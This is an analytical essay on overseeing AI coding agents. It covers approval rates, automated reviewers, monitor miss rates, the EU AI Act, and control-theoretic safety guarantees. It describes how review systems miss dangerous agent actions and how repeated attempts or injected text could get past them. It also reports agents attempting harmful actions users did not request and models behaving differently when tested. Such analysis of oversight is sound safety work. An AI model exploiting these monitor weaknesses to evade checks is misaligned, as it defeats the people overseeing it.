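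Claude Code users approve nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic first put the approval rate at 93%, and in August 2026 at 97%. A high rate is consistent with careful review, because most commands are harmless. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

To find out what people do with dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also imply how far the two overlapped:

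| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers' catches had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, but they caught six. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

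Testers also did worse as they handled more requests. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit would explain this decline, but part of it could also come from differences between testers, since those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The study probably understates how well human review can work. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was collecting evidence for a change to its own product. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Some of this gap may reflect different users or tasks, because users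 had chosen their own mode. A model also graded the harm. Together the two results are good evidence that routine approval catches little, but they don't show how well an engineer reviews one change to a system she is responsible for.

People can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar increase in experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, stressing that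 experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

The reasons for the interruptions somewhat favour the less optimistic reading. According to Claude's own classification, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Steering the agent in these ways is a kind of control, but it is weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones.

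Human involvement also decreases as tasks get harder. Among agents built on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Such pauses bring problems to a person's attention without requiring them to monitor the agent, but they depend on the agent recognising when it is unsure.

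### Reducing the agent's variety

One way to match an overseer to an agent is to give the agent fewer ways to go wrong. An agent without network access can't publish a password, so nobody has to watch for that. But the agent also loses useful actions, such as downloading a library that the repair needs. Chin and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which rules that keep an agent in line with its user's goals usually also limit how well it deals with unexpected problems.

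Restrictions also need maintenance. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of the machine, as safe but laborious because someone has to configure each new capability. People remove restrictions that become a nuisance. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A looser rule that users keep reduces the agent's variety more than a strict one they switch off.

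A standard format for cases sent to a human reviewer makes each decision quicker without restricting the agent's actions. Telukunta and colleagues propose that every case should state what the agent intended, how far it has departed from that, and what it suggests doing next. If this cut a review from 30 seconds to 10, the reviewer could handle 360 actions an hour instead of 120. But she would see only what the format includes, and Telukunta and colleagues warn that malicious text in a document could influence such a summary and so get past her.

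Batching replaces many small decisions with a few larger ones. If the agent groups its 600 actions into 20 plans of 30, the reviewer has three minutes for each plan. People seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Many of the plan rejections probably concern design or taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers people find. One careless approval also now covers 30 actions, and approving a plan doesn't determine which commands the agent will run to carry it out.

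### Amplifying the overseer

The alternative is to let software make most of the decisions and refer only some to a person. Claude Code's "auto mode", which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, works this way. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, partly because version control can undo the edits. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a fast classifier that errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

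Anthropic measured the downside of the second check using 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and 52 cases in which the agent tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's request.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, the fast classifier would wrongly block about 51 of 600 harmless actions, and the full procedure would block two or three. A person could review the 51 in about 25 minutes and might catch dangerous actions that the second look lets through. But if only one action an hour were dangerous, nearly everything she saw would be a false alarm, and she might soon approve those by habit as well. The 17% figure is also uncertain, since it corresponds to about nine of 52 cases. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 9% to 30% plausible.

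Handing over to a person after repeated blocks limits how long an agent can keep trying, but some attempts may succeed before the handover. If an agent makes three dangerous attempts and each independently has a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%. Similar attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be lower. Escalating after the first block would reduce the risk further but cause more interruptions.

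Random sampling takes less work than reviewing every action, and nobody can predict which actions the reviewer will see. But it finds rare violations slowly, and if the review happens after the action, it can't prevent irreversible harm. The approval gates that Telukunta and colleagues recommend avoid this by making the agent wait, but only before actions with serious consequences. Such a gate depends on recognising those actions correctly, so part of the overseer's job moves to whoever defines which actions count as serious.

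### Who regulates the automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is a regulator that can fail, so somebody has to check it. This doesn't require an endless chain of reviewers, because each level can deal with less variety than the one below. The automated reviewer decides on each action, while the person above it can set the rules and track its error rates, which may take only a few hours a month.

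To do that, she needs a way to measure the errors. Suppose an agent takes 4,800 actions a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and the automated reviewer misses 17% of those. The reviewer then lets through about 0.8 dangerous actions a day. If she checks 100 randomly chosen approved actions every day, she will find a missed one about once every two months. Planting violations is much faster, as it is for other monitors. With 100 realistic ones, she could estimate the miss rate to within about seven percentage points.

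Anthropic gave part of this job to Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, it missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. The test included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from memorising the examples.

The reviewer should also not depend on the agent's account of itself. The version Anthropic first described reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't sway it with a persuasive excuse. It therefore sometimes lacks context. If an agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

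This doesn't prevent errors in the reviewer's own judgement. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed change without intending to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer and the agent ran on models from the same company, so they may also share some blind spots. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different underlying models where failures would matter most, but this also requires evidence that the models' errors differ.

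They also recommend measuring the human part of the system, including whether people respond to escalations on time and how long an emergency stop takes in a drill, because "an ungoverned governor fails silently". This is most clearly needed for high-stakes changes to production systems, where Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves. That advice is consistent with its testers' poor results if reviewers have few such changes to check and enough time for each, but a company should test this with its own reviewers before relying on them.

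### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand such a system, intervene in what it does and override it. Telukunta and colleagues say this applies from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues say the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

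Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14, because an agent is not automatically a high-risk system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do. It counts an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but lists other duties, such as transparency, for a typical coding agent. It also points out that agents that carry out many steps without approval create an oversight gap that any technical standard for Article 14 will have to address. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

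The duty described by Janssen and by Gardhouse and colleagues concerns whether people can intervene, and it sets no minimum for anyone's variety. But Telukunta and colleagues present their inequality as the engineering condition for genuine oversight. The inequality would make a poor legal test. An overseer who can only press a stop button or let the agent continue could fail it and still be able to prevent every harmful action, if the agent has to wait for her response.

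Janssen asks the more practical question of whether a person could have intervened in a particular case. He argues that a record can answer this only if it shows that somebody had the authority to stop the agent and enough time to do so. An ordinary log of actions shows neither. If a log shows that one person approved 600 commands in an hour, she had an average of six seconds for each, but the log would also have to record whether each command waited for her decision, because otherwise some may have run before she saw them.

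## Where stability and safety guarantees fail for language-model policies

A proof that no command can do serious harm would help a reviewer who has six seconds to check each one. Control engineers have such proofs for some cars, drones and walking robots. These proofs rely on a few kinds of guarantee, each of which holds only under assumptions about the controller and the system it controls.

### Lyapunov functions

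A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If V always falls fast enough, the state must approach the goal, and the engineer doesn't have to calculate its path. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write the condition as

V̇ ≤ −γ(V)

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes, and γ(V) is zero at V = 0 and grows with V. A loop that runs in steps can meet a similar condition, V(x(t+1)) ≤ q·V(x(t)) with q below 1. In a heated room where each round halves the deviation, V = x² runs 16, 4, 1, so q = 0.25.

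The designer can also start from V and then look for a controller. If every state has some permitted input that lowers V fast enough, any Lipschitz controller that always picks such an input will bring the system to its goal. A controller is Lipschitz if a small change in the state changes the input it picks by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

### Input-to-state stability

Input-to-state stability (ISS) adds a disturbance w. As Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, defines it, a system is ISS if its state always satisfies a bound of the form

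|x(t)| ≤ b(|x(0)|, t) + g(max |w|)

The first term depends on the starting state and fades with time. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far and is zero if there has been none.

In the system x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 1, each disturbance shrinks by a fifth at every later step, so together the disturbances can add at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 to |x(t)|. Therefore |x(t)| ≤ 0.8ᵗ·|x(0)| + 5. A state that starts at 20 is within 7.2 of zero after ten steps, and the bound approaches 5 as t grows.

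A system can be stable without disturbances and still not be input-to-state stable (ISS). In Sontag's example, ẋ = −arctan(x) + w, the pull back towards zero never exceeds about 1.57, so a constant disturbance of 2 makes x grow forever. Similarly, if an agent adds four bugs an hour and a reviewer can fix at most three, the number of unfixed bugs keeps growing.

### Control barrier functions and safety filters

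A system can eventually reach its goal and still cause harm on the way. Safety means that bad things never happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. Ames and colleagues trace this distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced the notion of safety for programs in 1977. Asymptotic stability is a liveness property. The corresponding safety property is invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

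A control barrier function h describes the safe set as all states with h(x) ≥ 0. For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition is that every state has some permitted input u with

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is zero at zero and increases with h. The state may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly. A safety filter takes the command that some other controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest command that meets the condition.

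Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall h metres away at a commanded speed u, so that ḣ = −u, and let α(h) = 0.5h. The filter then allows at most 2 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, and at most 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre. At 4 metres, it reduces a planner command of 3 metres per second to 2 and leaves a command of 1 unchanged. The cart never reaches the wall, whatever speeds the planner commands.

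The filter is attractive for language models because the proof requires no assumption about the quality of the planner's decisions. It does require the correct f and g, an explicit formula for h, and a Lipschitz filtered controller.

A filter can also undo the original controller's stability. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts with controllers that would bring a system to its goal from any starting point, and studies the unwanted equilibria, unbounded trajectories and limit cycles that a filter can cause. For example, if the cart's destination lies behind the wall, the cart creeps up to the wall and stays there.

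### Switching between good controllers

A system that switches between controllers can diverge even if each controller would be stable on its own. Suppose a coding agent has two repair strategies. The first clears every bug in module A but turns each bug in module B into two new ones in A. The second does the same with the modules reversed. If the agent starts with one bug in B and uses only the first strategy, it has two bugs in A after one step and none after the next. If it instead alternates between the strategies, beginning with the first, the number of bugs doubles with each step.

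The remedy is to stay with each controller for long enough. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains the idea in terms of energy, which each switch adds and each stable controller then needs time to dissipate. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems is safe in this sense if it is slow enough on average. Let each controller shrink V at a rate γ, so that V̇ ≤ −γV, and let each switch multiply V by at most ν. The average time between switches then has to satisfy

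τ > ln ν / γ

With ν = 2 and γ = 0.1 per minute, running the controllers for more than 6.9 minutes on average between switches guarantees stability. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system may also be stable with faster switching.

### Distances and dynamics

All of these guarantees depend on measuring a distance, either to the goal or to the edge of a safe set. For the coding agent, the number of failing tests, which is the obvious candidate for V, violates both parts of the definition. V must be zero only at the goal, but the number of failing tests is also zero if the agent deletes those tests. V must also fall at every step, but good work often makes more tests fail. An agent that renames a function may break twelve tests before it updates the files that call the function.

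Embeddings provide distances between texts, but Tacheny uses these distances only to describe runs of limited length. A Lyapunov function would have to support a claim about behavior after the last recorded step.

Nosrati and colleagues are more hopeful, writing that analysing language models as state-space systems, including their controllability, observability and stability, can ensure "bounded, reliable outputs". Bounded outputs are easy to get, since a model can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But that bound permits a command that deletes a backup as well as one that lists a folder, so reliability would need a separate argument.

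The guarantee also requires correct equations for the plant. If the cart is on a slope that adds 0.5 metres per second towards the wall, but the filter is unchanged, a planner that always commands full speed drives the cart into the wall after 3.2 seconds, even though every command passed the filter. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) relaxes this requirement by aiming for provable safety with an uncertain model, but it still assumes a numerical state and a differentiable h.

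An operator who holds the weights of an LLM agent's model knows the model's internal dynamics exactly. But nobody has an equation for what a shell command does to a company's servers, because the effect depends on the files, programs and people involved. A proof about the model's activations can therefore cover the text of a command, but not the effects of running it.

### One large error in a thousand steps

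The disturbance in the ISS example never exceeded 1. Suppose instead that at each step it jumps to 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays within 1. The chance of at least one jump in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. When a jump occurs, the state can reach 0.8 × 5 + 100 = 104, so the bound of 5 no longer applies.

Sontag's inequality still holds, but with a largest disturbance of 100, the bound is now 500. A developer who monitors averages may not notice the problem, because one jump of 100 in a thousand steps adds only 0.1 per step on average and raises the average state by 0.5.

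This system recovers at a rate of 20% per step, so the state is back within 6 after 21 steps if no second jump follows. A room that overheats for 21 minutes may do no harm, but a deleted backup doesn't gradually return on its own.

The survey by Du and Chan, published in September 2026, has to deal with this problem because it treats the language model's error δ, the gap between the setting it gives a conventional controller and the ideal one, as a disturbance. The abstract describes hallucinations as "bounded disturbances", but the equation for δ is weaker. It says that

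P(|δ| > ε) ≤ p(ε)

for some function p, which may fall slowly as ε grows. That bounds the probability of a large error, not its size. Later, in their discussion of open problems, Du and Chan write that δ is "not yet a bounded disturbance", and that no current method supplies the uniform bound that ISS needs. One reason they give is that a language model stays confident when it is wrong, so its output probabilities don't reveal its error rate.

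The later passage is the accurate one. Their design template can still support a weaker result, which they allow for by mentioning "stochastic" stability. The chance that the error exceeds ε at least once in n calls is at most n·p(ε), even if the errors are related. With p(ε) = 0.001, ten calls carry a risk of at most 1%, but for 1,000 calls the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. A guarantee of this kind therefore needs a stated number of calls as well as an error rate.

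Simply restricting the settings can also guarantee a bounded error. If a language model chooses a room's target temperature and the software accepts only values from 18 to 22 °C, the error can't exceed 4 degrees, whatever the model writes. Du and Chan's equations include a step that converts the model's tokens into a valid setting, which has the same effect if the valid range is finite. This method isn't available for a coding agent's shell commands, which have no such range.

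### Small changes in the input

A Lipschitz controller responds to nearly identical situations with nearly identical commands. Analyses of other learned controllers rely on this property, but Du and Chan state that language models lack it. Tacheny claims, more cautiously, that nobody can verify it for prompt-driven loops. Strictly speaking, a Lipschitz constant always exists, because a context window of fixed length allows only a finite number of inputs, but it may be far too large to be useful.

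Suppose adding one word to the context raises the probability of "delete" from 0.49 to 0.51 and lowers the probability of "keep" by the same amount. Each probability has changed by only 0.02, but a model that always picks the likelier word now gives the opposite command. Larger changes also occur. Bhargava and colleagues used very short prompts to make some of a model's least likely next tokens the most likely.

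Du and Chan's template partly avoids this difficulty because it requires the conventional controller, not the language model, to respond smoothly. If the controller's command changes by at most L times any change in its settings, an error δ in the settings changes the command by at most L·|δ|. The language model can be arbitrarily erratic within the permitted range. This works only because a conventional controller sits between the model and the plant, and most coding agents have no such controller.

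### Safe sets that nobody can write down

For the cart, the safe set is every position in front of the wall. For text, the nearest equivalent is a classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe activations. *BarrierSteer* (2026) steers a model with barriers learned in this way. It aims for an approximate safe set and, according to its discussion section, gives no worst-case guarantee. The finite training data cannot cover all possible hidden states. A hidden state can also be classified as safe and still lead to unsafe text, because the output depends on later layers and the choice of tokens.

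In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger guarantee, that their filter keeps the generated text a chosen margin from the toxicity threshold throughout. Earlier filters could let the text come arbitrarily close to the threshold, which leaves no room for modelling errors. The proof covers a continuous-time model of the transformer that includes its feedforward layers. It requires that the text start with enough clearance, that the steering input be able to move the state in the necessary directions, and that the classifier's score respond to such movement. They illustrate the result with simulations on a small transformer.

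The proof concerns the classifier's score. If the classifier rates an insult as harmless, the filter can keep the full margin while the model writes the insult. A wider margin helps when the score is slightly wrong, but not when it is completely wrong.

Some tasks do have a safe set that people can write down. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model writes barrier functions for a simulated car, and a separate method uses them to keep the car in its lane. Different formulas for the same requirement did not affect safety, because the method works with the probability of staying safe rather than the form of the barrier. The approach depends on a quantity that is easy to measure, such as distance from the centre of a lane, and a requirement like "Don't embarrass the company" has no such measurement.

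### Agents that change their own controller

Most of the theorems also assume that the controller is a fixed function of the state. But a language model's behaviour depends on its context, so an agent that writes plans and notes into that context changes its own controller to some extent.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, March 2026) includes agency in its mathematical model. It defines agency as the authority to change the controller's parameters, strategy, architecture or goals while the system is running. A thermostat is autonomous because it works without help, but it lacks agency in this sense because it has no authority to change how it works. The paper distinguishes five levels of agency, each of which includes the powers of the levels before it.

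| Level | What the agent can change while it runs | Kind of system that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | fixed |
| 2 | parameters and memory | time-varying |
| 3 | which tool or controller to use, from a given set | switched |
| 4 | how the components connect | hybrid (gradual change with jumps) |
| 5 | goals and the design of the controller | hybrid, with a design that also evolves |

A coding agent that keeps notes and chooses between tools is at level 3. It reaches level 4 if it adds a planning step or a second model to its own workflow, and level 5 if it revises its own goals.

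Eslami and Yu show how the mechanisms combine. Suppose each controller shrinks V at a rate γ while its parameters stand still. If the parameters change at a speed of up to ρ, this can slow the decay by as much as L·ρ, where L measures how sensitive V is to the parameters. The dwell-time condition becomes

τ > ln ν / (γ − L·ρ)

Using the paper's figures of γ = 0.609 per second and ν = 2.2, the controllers need 1.30 seconds between switches if nothing adapts. With adaptation, at L = 0.8 and ρ = 0.15, they need 1.61 seconds. An agent that learns faster therefore has to switch less often. Always choosing whichever controller looks best can destabilise the system, because the best choice may change too quickly.

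Delay reduces the decay rate in the same way. Eslami and Yu add up the time an agent takes for inference, tool calls, switching and replanning, and call the largest total D. Their general condition is a budget:

γ > L·ρ + L′·η + β·D + ln ν₁/τ₁ + ln ν₂/τ₂

The terms on the right are penalties for adapting parameters, revising goals at a rate η, delay, switching controllers and rearranging components. Each term may be within the limit even when their sum exceeds it.

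The budget was tested in simulations of a system with two state variables and two controllers. In these simulations, each switch also counts as a rearrangement, so one term covers both.

| | Converging run | Diverging run |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remainder | +0.217 | −4.662 |

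Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the remainder reliably predicts instability, but two runs this far apart are weak evidence for that. In the diverging run, either adaptation or switching alone would have exceeded the budget, so the run doesn't test how the two combine. A separate map of stable and unstable runs is better evidence because it shows that longer delays require longer gaps between switches, as the theory predicts.

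The decay rate in the table is also doubtful because it comes from the second controller's matrix and omits the delayed term in the simulated system. When the delay is zero, that term adds to the matrix, and the slowest part of the state decays at about 0.10 per second. V grows with the square of the state, so it can shrink at a rate of no more than about 0.20 per second. Using 0.20 changes the remainder for the converging run from +0.217 to about −0.19. The run could still converge because the condition is only sufficient, but its convergence doesn't follow from the theorem.

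Two of the general theorem's assumptions contradict each other at level 5 when the goal is fixed at a nonzero value. One makes V measure the size of the parameters and goals as well as the state of the plant, so V can't fall below some positive level. The other requires V to shrink towards zero while the goal is fixed. The likely repair is to let V measure only the plant and the agent's memory, much as the simpler theorem's V measures only the plant. The same steps then prove that the plant and memory settle, but not that the goals do.

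Even with this repair, the results concern physical plants whose equations the engineer has specified, and the simulations contain no language model. Eslami and Yu set the ambiguity of language to zero and acknowledge that the sensitivity constants may be hard to verify for language models. Nobody can calculate the budget for a coding agent, because L, β and ν are unknown.

The hysteresis that Eslami and Yu use to prevent rapid switching does carry over as a design. A thermostat uses hysteresis when it turns on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. If a score must move from −1 to 1 before the system switches back, and can move by at most 0.5 per second, switches are at least 4 seconds apart. A score that a language model writes can jump from −1 to 1 in one step, so the proof fails for it. A timer in the scaffold would enforce the same gap without any assumption about the score.

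### Filters over a short list of actions

A safety filter does not need distances or smoothness if the agent has only a few possible actions. Let S be the set of safe states, and suppose the scaffold permits an action only if all its possible results are in S. An agent that starts in S then stays in S after any number of actions. This holds for any policy, even one chosen to make the agent leave S.

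Suppose the agent can read a project file, edit a file in the source folder or write a message to the user, and let S be the set of states in which the backups exist and nothing outside the source folder has changed. None of these three actions can take the project out of S. But if the developer adds "run the tests", the agent can write any program into a source file and have the test runner execute it. This fourth action therefore lets the agent do anything the machine allows, so the scaffold needs to isolate the test runner in addition to limiting the list of actions.

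S may also have to include the agent's history. Reading a password and sending a message can each be harmless, but sending a message after reading a password can leak it. Du and Chan describe a monitor that translates such rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and vetoes any action that would break them, though somebody still has to think of each rule. A colleague or another program can also take the project out of S by changing the same files.

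The filter does not guarantee progress. If every route to the goal requires a forbidden action, the agent gets stuck, like the cart at the wall. The scaffold then needs a way to hand the task back.

### Hard limits

The guarantees that are easiest to prove are limits on steps, spending and permissions. A scaffold can enforce a limit of 100 model calls whatever the model writes. A step limit also reduces exposure to rare errors. If the probability of a large error is 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one is 9.5% in 100 steps and 63% in 1,000.

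A limit restricts only what it counts, so a limit on steps won't stop an agent from deleting a folder, which takes one step. An agent that starts ten other agents can also use ten times its allowance unless they share one counter. For a spending limit, the scaffold has to check whether a purchase would exceed the limit before it goes through. If the scaffold checks the total only after each purchase, an agent with a limit of £50 can spend £49 and then buy something for £500.

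Permissions limit harm only while the mechanism that enforces them works. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no permission to enter the company's systems, and a proof that assumed a secure sandbox would not have applied to that attack.

### Verified controllers under a language-model planner

Du and Chan classify systems by the language model's role, and the guarantees weaken as the model controls the plant more directly. When the model works only at design time, for example by writing code for an industrial controller, engineers can verify the code before it is used, and all the classical theorems apply. When it supervises a running controller by changing its settings, that controller can remain stable. When it issues the actions itself, as some robot models do, there is little assurance beyond test results and whatever an external filter can enforce.

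If the planner in the second arrangement reads the plant's state and responds to it, the two form a loop. Sontag's result that a chain of ISS systems is itself ISS does not cover loops. A loop must also meet the condition of the small-gain theorem, which is roughly that a disturbance shrinks with each trip round the loop. To check this, an engineer would have to know how strongly the language model responds to the plant, which is the same missing constant as before. The planner can also switch modes too often, so the inner layer has to enforce a minimum time between switches.

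A verified controller guarantees only the property that somebody proved, so a car proven to stay in its lane can still drive to the wrong city. Verification may also reject everything the model proposes. Du and Chan report that when a checker returns counterexamples to a language model so that it can revise its plan, the loop often runs out of attempts before it finds a valid one. Verifying the language model itself isn't a practical alternative, because exact methods for verifying neural networks don't scale to models of that size.

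Coding agents have a few comparable layers. For example, a database can reject any change that would leave an order without a customer, no matter who wrote it, but this check can't detect that the agent has assigned the order to the wrong customer.

### Bounds for a stated distribution

A developer who can't prove that an error never happens can still estimate how often it does. If an agent completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious error, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on tasks of that kind is below about 0.1%. An error rate of 0.1%, as in the earlier example, would still mean a 63% chance of at least one error in the next 1,000 tasks. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 1%, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks without an error.

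*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict rare failures from fewer tests. A company that expects a million queries has to worry about the worst of them, which a smaller evaluation will probably miss. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour and converts this probability into a score. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. If the highest score in 10,000 queries is 2, and every increase of 0.5 makes such queries ten times rarer, the line predicts that the highest score in a million queries will be about 3.

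The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. Extreme-value theory gives some reason to expect this for many distributions, but not for all. The paper also acknowledges that the evaluation set may be too small to show how the tail behaves. If one rare phrase triggers the behaviour and no test query resembles it, the ten highest scores will not reflect the phrase's effect.

Conformal prediction, another statistical method in Du and Chan's survey, lets a planner defer to a person when the planner is too uncertain. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its usual form assumes that new tasks resemble the ones used to calibrate it. The sampling bounds of Cheng and colleagues similarly depend on the chosen inputs.

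An agent can violate the assumption that tests represent real use even if its users don't change. Its earlier actions determine much of what it reads next, so a test of single steps may not represent the fortieth step of a real run. Testing whole runs solves this but costs more per test. Even whole runs are unrepresentative if the model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently, a problem that also undermines the separation principle. Attackers are even harder to test for, because they choose their inputs after seeing what works. A model that errs on one in 100,000 ordinary requests may still err every time on the one request that an attacker keeps sending.
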